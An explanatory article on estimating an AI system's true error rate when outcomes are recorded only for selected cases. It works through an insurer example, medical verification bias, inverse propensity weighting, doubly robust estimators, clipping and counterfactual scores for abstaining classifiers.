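# Estimating an AI system's true error rate when outcomes are recorded only for selected cases

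## How selection hides a system's errors

Selective labels are data that record the true outcome only for cases that an earlier decision selected. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. A hospital finds out whether a patient's coronary arteries are blocked only if a doctor sends that patient for imaging. An organisation that wants to measure its AI system's error rate often has to use such data, because the system or the staff working with it chose which cases to investigate. The error rate among those cases may be much higher or much lower than the rate over all cases, and collecting more records of the same kind does not narrow the difference.

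### An insurer with 100,000 claims

Suppose an insurer gives an AI system 100,000 claims. The system reads each claim's recorded features, such as the policy terms, the invoice and the claimant's history, and answers either "pay" or "refuse". When its confidence is low, it escalates the claim to a human reviewer. It escalates 20,000 claims and decides the other 80,000, the accepted cases, alone. "Accepted" means that the system's answer stands without review, even if that answer is to refuse the claim. The system's answer is wrong on 4,000 of the escalated claims (20%) and 800 of the accepted ones (1%).

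These numbers are hypothetical, but the arrangement is common. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes claims processing that sends uncertain cases to human experts, and reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

Let x be a claim's recorded features, ŷ the system's answer, and y the true outcome, which in this example is the decision that the policy really calls for. The variable s is 1 if somebody observes y and 0 if nobody does. The true error rate, P(ŷ ≠ y), is the share of all cases, selected or not, on which the system's own answer is or would have been wrong. An escalated claim that the system got wrong still counts as an error, even if a reviewer corrects the decision before any money moves.

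The rate splits into a part that somebody sees and a part that nobody sees:

P(ŷ ≠ y) = P(s = 1) × P(ŷ ≠ y | s = 1) + P(s = 0) × P(ŷ ≠ y | s = 0)

If reviewers check exactly the escalated claims, this comes to 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048, or 4.8%. The insurer gets the shares 0.2 and 0.8 by counting claims, and the 0.20 from its reviewers. Nothing in its records supplies the 0.01. The full table, which no one at the insurer can see, is this:

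| | System's answer wrong | System's answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Accepted | 800 | 79,200 | 80,000 |
| Total | 4,800 | 95,200 | 100,000 |

When reviewers check only escalated claims, the insurer can fill in the top row. It knows that the accepted row totals 80,000 but not how that total divides between the two cells, so it has to leave both cells and the column totals blank. An analyst who divides known errors by checked claims gets 20%, more than four times the true rate.

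In the opposite arrangement, the insurer audits every accepted payment and refusal at the end of the year, but its reviewers settle the escalated claims without recording whether the system was right. The accepted row is full and the two escalated cells are empty, so the same division gives 1%, about a fifth of the true rate. Each figure is accurate for the group it comes from, but it is a mistake to read either as the rate for all claims.

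A third mistake is to count every unchecked case as correct. The analyst then divides 4,000 errors by 100,000 claims and reports 4%. This is close to the true 4.8% only because the system happens to do well on accepted claims. If it were wrong on 8,000 of them, the true rate would be 12% and the analyst would still report 4%. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the medical form of this mistake, in which researchers building a prediction model record untested patients as free of the disease. If doctors test one group less than another, the undertested group looks healthier than it is.

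The table also shows how well escalation works as an alarm for the system's own errors. It can fail in two ways. Missed errors are wrong answers that go through without review, which happened to 800 of the 4,800 errors (16.7%). False alarms are right answers that the system escalates, which happened to 16,000 of the 95,200 right answers (16.8%). From the escalated row alone, the insurer can count false alarms but cannot calculate their rate, because it does not know the total number of right answers. It learns nothing about missed errors. Worse, an analyst who uses only the checked claims will find that escalation caught 100% of the known errors, and she would find this for any system, because the only errors she knows of are in escalated claims.

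Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove a closely related result for measures of fairness in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. One such measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of qualified applicants that a lender approves in each of two groups. The lender can see repayment only for the applicants it approves. If it computes the measure on those applicants alone, the share is 100% in each group and the gap is zero, however unevenly it treats the groups.

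### Truth that nobody checks and truth that never comes about

An incorrect insurance or welfare payment, such as one from SNAP, the US food assistance programme, is wrong whether or not anyone reviews it. In these settings, each unrecorded outcome has a definite value, and a reviewer could still find it with some hours of work.

A refused loan has no repayment or default for even the most careful audit to find. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But there was no such record when the officer had refused an application that the model would have approved. The true outcome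 for such an applicant can only mean what would have happened if the lender had made the loan, which statisticians call a potential outcome.

Valdrighi and colleagues treat both kinds of missing truth within one framework, which is reasonable for much of the mathematics, but the remedies differ greatly in practice. The insurer can pay for reviews of accepted claims without changing any decisions, whereas the lender has to grant loans that its own rule would refuse and bear the losses. D'Amour notes that a default after a bad approval is visible and loses the lender money, while the refusal of someone who would have repaid is invisible and harms the applicant. The lender therefore has less motive to investigate wrongful refusals, which are the errors its records omit.

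A case can have a true answer that nobody is able to check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a 2011 review by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, lists reasons why medical researchers leave patients unverified. When a scan for spreading cancer shows hot spots, a surgeon can biopsy them, but a clean scan shows nothing to biopsy. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye, can confirm a clot in the lung, but doctors now consider it unethical for patients at low risk. Sometimes the reason is unknown. In one prostate cancer study, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for a biopsy, but 54 of those 145 never had one.

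An organisation may also fill the empty cells with something weaker than a proper check. An insurer might treat the absence of a complaint as proof that an accepted claim was right, though a customer who received too much has little reason to complain. De Groot and colleagues describe the same substitution in a study of a simple elbow test for fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result had a telephone call seven to ten days later. The original researchers pooled the results of the two checks as if they were equivalent. When de Groot and colleagues recalculated accuracy against X-rays alone, the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the 97% target.

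### Who does the selecting

In much of the research on selective labels, the selector is a person, such as a judge who releases a defendant or a doctor who orders a test. Some recent AI deployments are designed the same way. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Project Nemo helps with the surge of simple claims after natural disasters. Its AI agents make recommendations, and a claims professional makes every payout decision.

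In the running example, the AI itself selects the cases, using a threshold on its own confidence. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formally models this arrangement, in which an outcome is observed only if the deployed model's score reaches a cut-off. In a small example from the paper, every outcome the decision-maker observes has the same value, so the records contain no variation to learn from.

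People and software can also select cases in turn. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two schemes for reviewing benefit cases. In one, staff review only the cases an AI has flagged. In the other, unflagged cases also remain open to ordinary review. When the simulated AI caught 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met their target under the first scheme and 25 under the second. The simulation also includes types of error that the AI can never flag, and nobody would learn of those under the first scheme.

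Who or what selects the cases matters because nearly every method for recovering the true error rate relies on two conditions. Both concern the observation probability, or propensity, which is the chance that a case with given recorded features has its outcome observed. Overlap, also called positivity or full support, requires this chance to be above zero for every kind of case. If reviewers never open a dental claim under 50 euros, overlap fails for small dental claims, and no one can tell from the records how the system does on them.

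Unconfoundedness requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is observed is unrelated to its outcome. It is also called "missing at random", which misleads many newcomers because it does not require a random sample. The assumption can hold even if reviewers open large claims ten times as often as small ones, provided that the amount is recorded and that they choose at random among claims with the same recorded features. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, distinguishes this from the stricter case in which checking is unrelated to anything, and from the problematic case in which it depends on something unrecorded.

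When both conditions hold, a quantity such as the error rate is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind, together with the assumptions, would determine it exactly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the performance of algorithms is identified under these two conditions, but only partially identified when a judge or other decision-maker sees information that is missing from the record. Partial identification gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest values that the data and assumptions allow.

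When a person selects the cases, unconfoundedness is the assumption most at risk. D'Amour describes "intangibles" that influence a person's decision but are never recorded, and Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put such influences at the centre of the identification problem. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how much damage they can do when predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some of this disease leaves no trace on the ECG. A patient with a normal-looking ECG therefore tends to get invasive testing only if something else alarms the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood result, and the model has none of that information.

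At the most selective setting in their simulation, a patient with the least worrying ECG has an 81.5% chance of being tested if the hidden kind of disease is present and a 13.5% chance if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among tested patients with that ECG are about six times the odds in the whole population (0.815 ÷ 0.135). Among untested patients with the same ECG, they are about a fifth of the population odds (0.185 ÷ 0.865). A model trained on tested patients will therefore associate a reassuring ECG with higher risk.

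Something like this seems to have happened with real patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone catheterization, the invasive test, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because untested patients have no catheterization result and the second set uses major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in. But a change of outcome would be more likely to weaken a ranking than reverse it.

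An AI selector mostly endangers overlap. If the insurer logs everything the system used, including its confidence, no hidden information can influence which claims it escalates, so unconfoundedness holds. But it holds only trivially, because the system escalates either all or none of the claims with identical records. The observation probability is 1 below the confidence threshold and 0 above it, so no accepted claim ever had a chance of review. Chang and Wiens make the same point about medicine, where sharp rules about who qualifies for a test leave "holes" in the data. The insurer can detect this failure by looking at its escalation rule. Failures of unconfoundedness are harder to detect because, as de Groot and colleagues observe, nobody can test for the influence of unrecorded information with data that lack it.

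### The name and its medical ancestor

The term "selective labels" comes from Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of those who come before the court. They also proposed a way around this problem that uses differences between decision-makers.

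Medical statisticians had by then been writing about nearly the same problem for almost forty years. Alonzo traces the term "work-up bias" to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein and "verification bias" to one by Begg and Greenes in 1983. The standard example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the level is above some threshold, commonly 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information on how many men below the threshold have cancer. The test result determines which patients can be used to check the test's accuracy, much as the insurer's AI determines which claims can be used to check its own.

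Verification bias remained common after it was known. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews. In the first, 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. The later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Alonzo gives an example of how selective verification distorts a test's measured accuracy. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease. A test correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, and those verified negatives include 2 sick people and 81 healthy ones. Among verified patients, the test appears to detect 80 of 82 cases of disease, or 98%, when it really detects 80%. It appears to correctly identify only 81 of 171 healthy people as healthy, or 47%, when the true rate is 90%. Its overall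 error rate appears to be 92 in 253, or 36%, when it is really 11%.

Yet the disease rates within each test result are still correct. Disease is present in 2 of the 83 verified negatives, the same 2.4% as in all 830, because the doctors' choice of whom to verify depended only on the test result. Each verified negative can therefore represent ten people, and multiplying the 2 with the disease and the 81 without it by ten restores the missing part of the table. The insurer can't make this correction because it checks none of its accepted claims.

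## Reweighting recorded cases when selection is random and logged

Suppose the insurer now selects claims for review at random, which makes a correction like Alonzo's possible. The system used to escalate all 20,000 low-confidence claims, referred to here as escalated-type claims. Each of these is now reviewed with probability 0.2, and each of the other 80,000 with probability 0.01. The software draws a random number for each claim to determine whether it is reviewed, and records the claim's review probability. The system's answers are the same as before, so its true error rate is still 4.8%.

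If the counts come out exactly as expected, the year's reviews look like this:

| | Claims | Chance of review | Reviewed | Wrong among reviewed | Weight of each | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated-type | 20,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 800 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Other | 80,000 | 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 4,800 | 808 | | 4,800 |

The naive error rate is 16.8% (808 errors in 4,800 reviews). Inverse propensity weighting instead counts each reviewed claim in proportion to one divided by its probability of being reviewed, which gives an estimated 4,800 errors in 100,000 claims, or 4.8%.

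### Treating a review as an action

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Much of its theory concerns the contextual bandit, a setting in which a system receives some context, takes one action and records the reward of that action only. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the ad it displayed but has no such data for the ads it did not display.

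The insurer's problem takes the same form if we treat reviewing a claim and leaving it as the two possible actions. The context is the record x, which here includes the system's answer and its confidence. The "reward" for reviewing is e, which is 1 if the system's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The logging policy, the rule used when the records were made, is the lottery, which selects a claim for review with probability p(x). The target policy is to review every claim, so its average reward is the true error rate.

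To evaluate a target policy, an analyst multiplies each logged reward by a ratio, which is the target policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. The target policy here is to review every claim, so the ratio for an unreviewed claim is 0 and its unknown outcome adds nothing to the sum. The ratio for a reviewed claim is 1/p(x), which gives the weights of 5 and 100 in the table.

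*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) sets up film ratings this way, where "observe" means that a user rated the film. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) does the same for classifiers that may decline to answer. There the evaluator knows the true label but not the classifier's answer when it abstains, which is the reverse of the insurer's position. In both cases the missing quantity is e, so the same formulas apply.

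### Why the weighted estimate is unbiased

For n claims, with s = 1 if a reviewer opened the claim and p̂(x) for the probability in the log, the weighted estimate is

(1/n) Σ s·e / p̂(x)

Let m(x) be the error rate among all claims with record x. The expected value of one term is then

E[ s·e / p̂(x) ] = E[ E(s·e | x) / p̂(x) ]

= E[ p(x)·m(x) / p̂(x) ], by unconfoundedness

= E[ m(x) ], because the log is correct (p̂ = p) and overlap keeps p(x) above zero

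= P(ŷ ≠ y)

Unconfoundedness justifies splitting the average of a product into a product of averages in the second line. The lottery guarantees unconfoundedness because a random number carries no information about whether the claim was right. Overlap makes the division valid. If some kind of claim had no chance of review, its errors would never enter the sum. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate then falls short by exactly the amount those cases contribute.

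Schnabel and colleagues use an even shorter argument, which treats every error as fixed and only the observations as random. A case with error e and selection probability p then contributes e × p/p = e on average. This argument doesn't require the claims to be similar or the draws to be independent. If reviewers open files in randomly chosen batches of fifty, the estimate may be much noisier, but it stays unbiased as long as each file's selection probability is correct.

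Survey statisticians used this idea long before any of this work, interviewing some groups at higher rates than others and weighting the answers to compensate. Both bandit papers by Dudík and collaborators cite Horvitz and Thompson (1952) for the estimator. Rubin (1976) later introduced the term "missing at random" in his framework for missing data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data within that framework.

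### Eight errors and most of the uncertainty

Unbiasedness is a statement about the average over many hypothetical lotteries, and the insurer runs only one. If the draws are independent and the 100,000 claims are fixed, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(1/n²) Σ e·(1 − p)/p

with the sum running over all claims. Each of the 4,000 errors among escalated-type claims adds 0.8/0.2 = 4, for a total of 16,000. Each of the 800 errors among the others adds 0.99/0.01 = 99, for a total of 79,200. The sum is 95,200, its square root is about 309, and dividing by 100,000 gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 4.2% to 5.4%.

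So 83% of the variance comes from the 8 errors that each count 100 times. One more or one fewer of these would move the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, while one more error among the 800 would move it by only 0.005.

The insurer's lottery uses poorly chosen probabilities. If it had reviewed each claim with the same 4.8% probability, the variance formula would still have given 95,200, so concentrating reviews on suspicious claims did not make the estimate more precise. Reviewing 2,400 claims of each type would have taken the same total effort and cut the standard error to 0.23 points. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to choose logging probabilities, and notes that most research on estimators treats them as given even though they greatly affect the estimate's error in finite samples.

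Very small review probabilities can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. Suppose each of the 80,000 other claims had a 1 in 10,000 chance of review. Reviewers would open about eight of them, and in roughly 92 lotteries out of 100 they would find no error among them. The estimate would then be about 4.0%. Its calculated standard error would be only 0.13 points, because the formula can use only the errors that reviewers found. In most of the remaining lotteries, reviewers would find one error, which would count 10,000 times and raise the estimate to about 14%. The estimates would still average 4.8% over all lotteries, but hardly any lottery would give a figure near that.

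Real logs contain weights far more extreme than these. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released records of over 103 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo, whose system had chosen products at random with known probabilities. For banners with six products, the largest inverse probability exceeded two quadrillion. They warn that the usual confidence intervals, which assume a roughly normal distribution, are unreliable for such subsets of the data.

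Review rates also change over time. Suppose the insurer reviews the other claims at a rate of 0.01 until June and 0.05 afterwards. If it weights claims by the rate for their half of the year, each error found before June counts 100 times, and these errors contribute most of the variance. If claims in the two halves are alike, the insurer can use the average rate of 0.03 for the whole year, and each error then counts about 33 times. This roughly halves the variance from this group and keeps the estimate unbiased. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the weights that minimise variance while keeping the estimate unbiased when records come from several logging policies.

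### When the log is wrong

If a programming mistake logs 0.1 for the escalated-type claims when the lottery really used 0.2, the 800 errors count ten times each instead of five, and the estimate becomes (8,000 + 800) / 100,000 = 8.8%. More data would make the insurer more confident in this wrong figure without correcting it.

Lefortier and colleagues describe a check that needs no outcomes. If the probabilities are right, the weights average about 1 over the whole log, with unobserved cases counted as zero. With the mistake, the weights add up to 4,000 × 10 + 800 × 100 = 120,000 over 100,000 claims, an average of 1.2. Chance alone would move the average by about 0.03, so the insurer would notice the error.

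This check can fail even when the log is accurate. When Lefortier and colleagues used the two-product banners to evaluate a policy of choosing uniformly at random, the weights averaged 0.931, with a 99% interval of plus or minus 0.048 that excluded 1, although the researchers had reason to trust the log. The average falls short because a sample will usually miss the rarest and heaviest weights.

The check also cannot detect a failure of unconfoundedness. Suppose reviewers ignore the lottery for escalated-type claims and use their own judgment, opening 30% of the wrong answers and 17.5% of the right ones. They still open 4,000 files, or 20%, so the weights still average exactly 1. But they find 1,200 errors instead of 800, and the estimate is 6.8%.

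If the log is missing or suspect, the insurer can estimate the probabilities by counting. It reviewed 4,000 of 20,000 escalated-type claims, so the probability was about 0.2. Estimating can be worthwhile even when the true probabilities are available. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) proves that weighting by consistently estimated probabilities is more efficient than weighting by the known ones. In the insurer's case the gain is tiny, from 0.31 points to 0.30. It comes from correcting for chance variation in how many claims are selected. If the lottery picks 840 of the other claims instead of 800, the estimated probability rises to 0.0105 and each error among them counts slightly less.

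Counting works here because the insurer knows which feature determined the review rate. When nobody designed the selection, the analyst has to guess which features determined it. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model's written reasoning drives its answer, when the tester keeps only the problems the model solved. It estimates each problem's chance of inclusion from the number of reasoning steps. Weighting by a smooth curve fitted to those chances removed 23% of the gap between the selected problems and the full set, and weighting by separate estimates for each stratum removed 34%.

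### Predicting the outcomes instead

An analyst can also avoid weights altogether. The direct method fits a model m̂(x) of the error rate to the reviewed claims, applies it to every claim, reviewed or not, and averages the predictions:

(1/n) Σ m̂(x)

If the model predicts 20% for escalated-type claims and 1% for the others, the average is 4.8%. The variance is usually low because no claim gets a weight of 100, but the estimate may be biased. Dudík and colleagues point out that the analyst fits such a model without regard to the target policy, so it may be inaccurate for the cases that matter most to the estimate. Five-sixths of the insurer's reviews concern escalated-type claims, so a flexible model would learn most about that type, even though four-fifths of all claims are of the other type.

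The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the reviewed claims to correct it:

(1/n) Σ [ m̂(x) + (s / p̂(x)) · (e − m̂(x)) ]

If the model wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for escalated-type claims, the direct method gives 2.8%. Among the 4,000 reviewed claims of that type, the model predicts 400 errors and reviewers find 800. Weighted by 5, the surplus of 400 adds 2,000 errors, or 2 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 4.8%. If the model is right but the log is wrong, the surplus is zero, so its weight doesn't matter. If both are wrong, the surplus of 400 is weighted by 10 instead of 5, and the estimate is 6.8%.

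| | Log right (0.2) | Log wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Doubly robust, model right (20%) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Doubly robust, model wrong (10%) | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average of a product, (1 − p/p̂) × (m̂ − m). The first factor is zero if the log is right, and the second is zero if the model is right. In the bottom right cell, the product is (1 − 2) × (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.1 for a fifth of the claims, so the bias is 2 percentage points. The formula also suggests why combining two moderately good guesses can work better than using either alone, since the product of two small errors is smaller than either error. This improvement isn't guaranteed when both guesses are bad.

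The doubly robust estimator came to machine learning from statistics. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) credit its form to Cassel and colleagues, who proposed it for regression in 1976, and cite work by Robins and others in the 1990s on incomplete data. They give the example of an opinion survey that some people do not answer. A pollster can use age, sex and income either to estimate how likely each person is to respond or to predict the missing opinions. The doubly robust estimate uses both and is unbiased if either is accurate. Their contribution was to apply the method to policy evaluation and to calculate its bias and variance when both estimates are somewhat wrong.

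The analysis assumes that the analyst fits the model and corrects it on different cases. Choe and colleagues ensure this by cross-fitting. They split the records into several parts, fit the models on all but one, compute the corrections on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. The usual confidence interval is then valid in large samples if the error in the selection probabilities times the error in the model shrinks faster than 1/√n. Flexible machine-learning models can meet that condition even when each model's own error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If an insurer knows its lottery exactly, the error in the selection probabilities is zero.

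Such an insurer therefore gains only precision from the outcome model, and perhaps not much. In the variance formula, (e − m̂)² replaces e, so the model helps only to the extent that it predicts which answers are wrong. With the correct rates of 20% and 1%, the standard error falls only from 0.31 points to 0.30. Even a model that could identify a tenth of the other claims containing four-fifths of their errors would lower it only to 0.29. The insurer would gain more by using that model to set the lottery's selection probabilities. If it drew half of the 800 reviews from the risky tenth and half from the rest, weighting alone would give a standard error of 0.24 points.

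Ulichney and Coston extend the doubly robust estimator to a population with no checked outcomes, such as next year's claims. They multiply each weight by the frequency of that kind of case in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. If escalated-type claims grew from 20% to 40% of the insurer's business, the estimated error rate would be 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 8.6%. The method also assumes that claims with the same record keep the same error rate from one year to the next.

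### Ratios, and dividing by the weights

With plain weighting, the standard error depends on whether the analyst weights the wrong answers or the right ones. Weighting the right answers and subtracting the resulting accuracy from 100% still gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but its standard error is 2.8 points, nine times larger than from weighting the wrong ones. Nearly all the other claims are right, so this estimate varies with how many of them the lottery picks.

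Self-normalization removes this dependence by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of claims:

Σ (s·e / p̂) / Σ (s / p̂)

The self-normalized error rate and accuracy always add up to 100%, and both stay between 0 and 100%. For the insurer, the standard error is 0.32 points for either one, which is slightly worse than plain weighting of the errors and far better than plain weighting of the right answers. Self-normalization also reduces the effect of a wrong log, from 8.8% to 7.3% in the earlier example, but does not eliminate it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes self-normalization as a common default for evaluation, partly because it has no settings to tune.

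The ratio estimate has a small bias. Its numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as records accumulate.

Many quantities an organisation wants are ratios, such as the share of the system's errors that escalation misses. For the insurer, the weighted estimate of that share is 800 / (4,000 + 800) = 16.7%, which matches the true figure. Over repeated lotteries, the estimate would average about 0.3 percentage points too low. This bias is small compared with the standard error of about 4.9 points, and it shrinks faster than the standard error as the number of reviews grows.

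Pinterest computes such a ratio for a live system, described in *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A model scores images and text that simpler filters could not settle. Items above a threshold go to human reviewers. The rest pass automatically, subject to random audits, and the system logs the audit probabilities. The miss rate is the weighted count of low-quality items that passed, divided by the weighted count of low-quality items among all labelled items. By this estimate, the model missed 13.18% of low-quality items while passing 41.99% of the items it scored. The module it replaced had passed 20.48%, with a slightly higher estimated miss rate.

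Gao and colleagues also report unweighted figures as a secondary check. These can differ greatly from the weighted ones for good reasons. The insurer's unweighted miss rate, for example, would be 8 in 808, or 1%.

### What clipping costs

Gao and colleagues, like many practitioners, clip extreme weights, capping them so that no single case can dominate. If the insurer caps its weights at 50, the 8 errors weighted above 50 count for 400 instead of 800, and the estimate falls to 4.4%. The standard error drops to 0.19 points, but the 95% interval now runs from 4.0% to just under 4.8% and narrowly excludes the true error rate. The estimated miss rate falls proportionally more, from 16.7% to 9.1%, because clipping lowers the error count only in the group that went through unreviewed.

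Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, replace every probability below some floor with the floor itself, which has the same effect as capping the weights. They prove that when the probabilities are accurate and rewards are non-negative, the expected estimate never exceeds the true value, so any bias is downward. Underestimating is cautious when a company is estimating its advertising income, but underestimating an AI system's error rate makes the system look more accurate than it is.

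The effect of a ceiling depends on how many cases it changes. In a simulation in *Beyond IPS* (2026), ceilings of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another, presumably because few weights exceeded 10. At the insurer, a ceiling of 50 affects every claim outside the escalated type, or 80% of the business. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) proposes smoothly damping large weighted values instead. This also adds bias to reduce variance, but the paper proves limits on that bias.

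An analyst who clips can at least report how much error the clipping might have hidden. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives a method that drops every case whose weight is above the ceiling, then calculates the lowest and highest error rates possible given the missing cases. With a ceiling of 50, the insurer drops all 800 reviews of other claims. The remaining errors come to 4.0% of all claims, and the remaining weights average 0.2 instead of 1, so 80% of claims are unaccounted for. The overall error rate would be 4% if the system were right on all of those claims and 84% if it were wrong on all of them.

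The method reports this range separately from the ordinary sampling error because the two are reduced in different ways. More reviews under the same lottery reduce the sampling error but do not narrow the range from 4% to 84%. That range narrows only if the insurer raises the chance of review for the claims it dropped.

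## Why fixed decision thresholds leave the error rate unidentified

Suppose the insurer ends its lottery and returns to its fixed confidence threshold, so that reviewers check all 20,000 escalated claims and none of the other 80,000. The true error rate is then no longer identified.

Suppose two insurers use this rule. The system is wrong on 800 of the accepted claims at one insurer and 8,000 at the other. Reviewers at both companies open the same 20,000 escalated claims and find the same 4,000 errors, so their records are identical, but the true error rates are 4.8% and 12%. Any method that uses only the records must give both insurers the same estimate, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

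### Software and people as selectors

People who select cases often use information missing from the record, whereas software can use only its inputs. Narita and Yata (2021) build a general method on this difference in *Algorithm is Experiment*. Unconfoundedness holds by construction if the analyst has all the inputs and can compute what the algorithm would do for any input values.

Some real systems do not log every input they use. If the insurer's system reads a customer's earlier emails but the log keeps only the claim form, the emails confound the estimate, as a judge's unrecorded impressions do. Staff can also introduce confounding by opening extra claims on a hunch. Narita and Yata distinguish the algorithm's recommendation from what people then do about it. Even when every input is logged, only the recommendation is sure to be unconfounded.

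Even with a complete log, overlap fails under a fixed threshold. An analyst can make overlap seem to hold by leaving out the confidence score. Suppose she sorts claims only by type, and the system escalates a fifth of each type. Every claim then appears to have had a 20% chance of review, so each of the 4,000 errors counts five times, and the weighted estimate is 20%, the same as the naive rate. But unconfoundedness now fails instead, because the system used the omitted score to pick out its likely mistakes.

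Human decisions can violate overlap as well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers situations where human experts decide one kind of case so consistently that its outcome is never recorded. It proposes treating their agreement as information about the right answer. The insurer can't treat its system's consistent acceptance of a kind of claim the same way, because it is testing whether those acceptances are correct.

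### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues define the counterfactual score of a classifier that may abstain as the average score it would get if it were not allowed to abstain. In their example, a company offers a free image classifier that declines some images and a paid version that classifies all of them. A customer wants to judge the paid version from the free one's answers.

Let S be the score of the classifier's answer on an image, and let R be 1 if it abstains. Then

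E[S] = P(R = 0) × E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1) × E[S | R = 1]

The customer can calculate everything here except the last factor. The split is the same as for the insurer's error rate, but the remedy differs because the customer knows the truth and lacks only the classifier's answers. The classifier's owner can run it on the withheld images at almost no cost, while the insurer has to pay somebody to investigate. The direction of the bias also differs. An abstaining classifier usually withholds its worst answers, so its visible score is too high. The insurer's system tends to leave its best answers unchecked, so the visible 20% makes it look worse than it is.

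The counterfactual score measures how good the classifier's answers are, not how well it chooses when to abstain. Choe and colleagues contrast it with an earlier measure that also gives credit for abstaining on answers that would have been wrong. In their example, two classifiers get every case right in one half of the data and abstain on 80% of cases in the other half, where one is 80% accurate and the other 60%. Their counterfactual scores are 0.90 and 0.80. On the earlier measure they score 0.66 and 0.72, so the less accurate classifier scores higher because it withholds more wrong answers. An insurer that wants to know its system's true error rate needs the counterfactual score.

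The missing-at-random condition holds because, for a given image, the score depends only on the true label, while abstention depends only on the image and perhaps a random draw. The label cannot affect abstention if the classifier has never had access to it, so the proof requires test data that are independent of the training data. If an insurer retrains its system on reviewed claims and then tests the new version on those same claims, the proof no longer applies.

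Overlap requires the classifier to have at least a small probability of answering on every image. If it always declines certain images, it could be arbitrarily bad on them without changing anything the customer sees. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to build in such a probability. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) calls random abstention impractical for systems that hand cases to human experts. The paper's method doesn't need random abstention, but it estimates something much narrower than the counterfactual score.

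An estimate can also be correct by luck when overlap fails. In one test, Choe and colleagues gave two copies of the same image classifier different fixed thresholds for abstaining. The true difference in counterfactual score was zero, and the doubly robust interval (−0.005 to 0.018) included it. They explain that the copies happened to abstain on similar images and had fairly similar hidden scores on them (0.604 and 0.576), which they could check only because they had the hidden answers.

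### Three estimates from the same records

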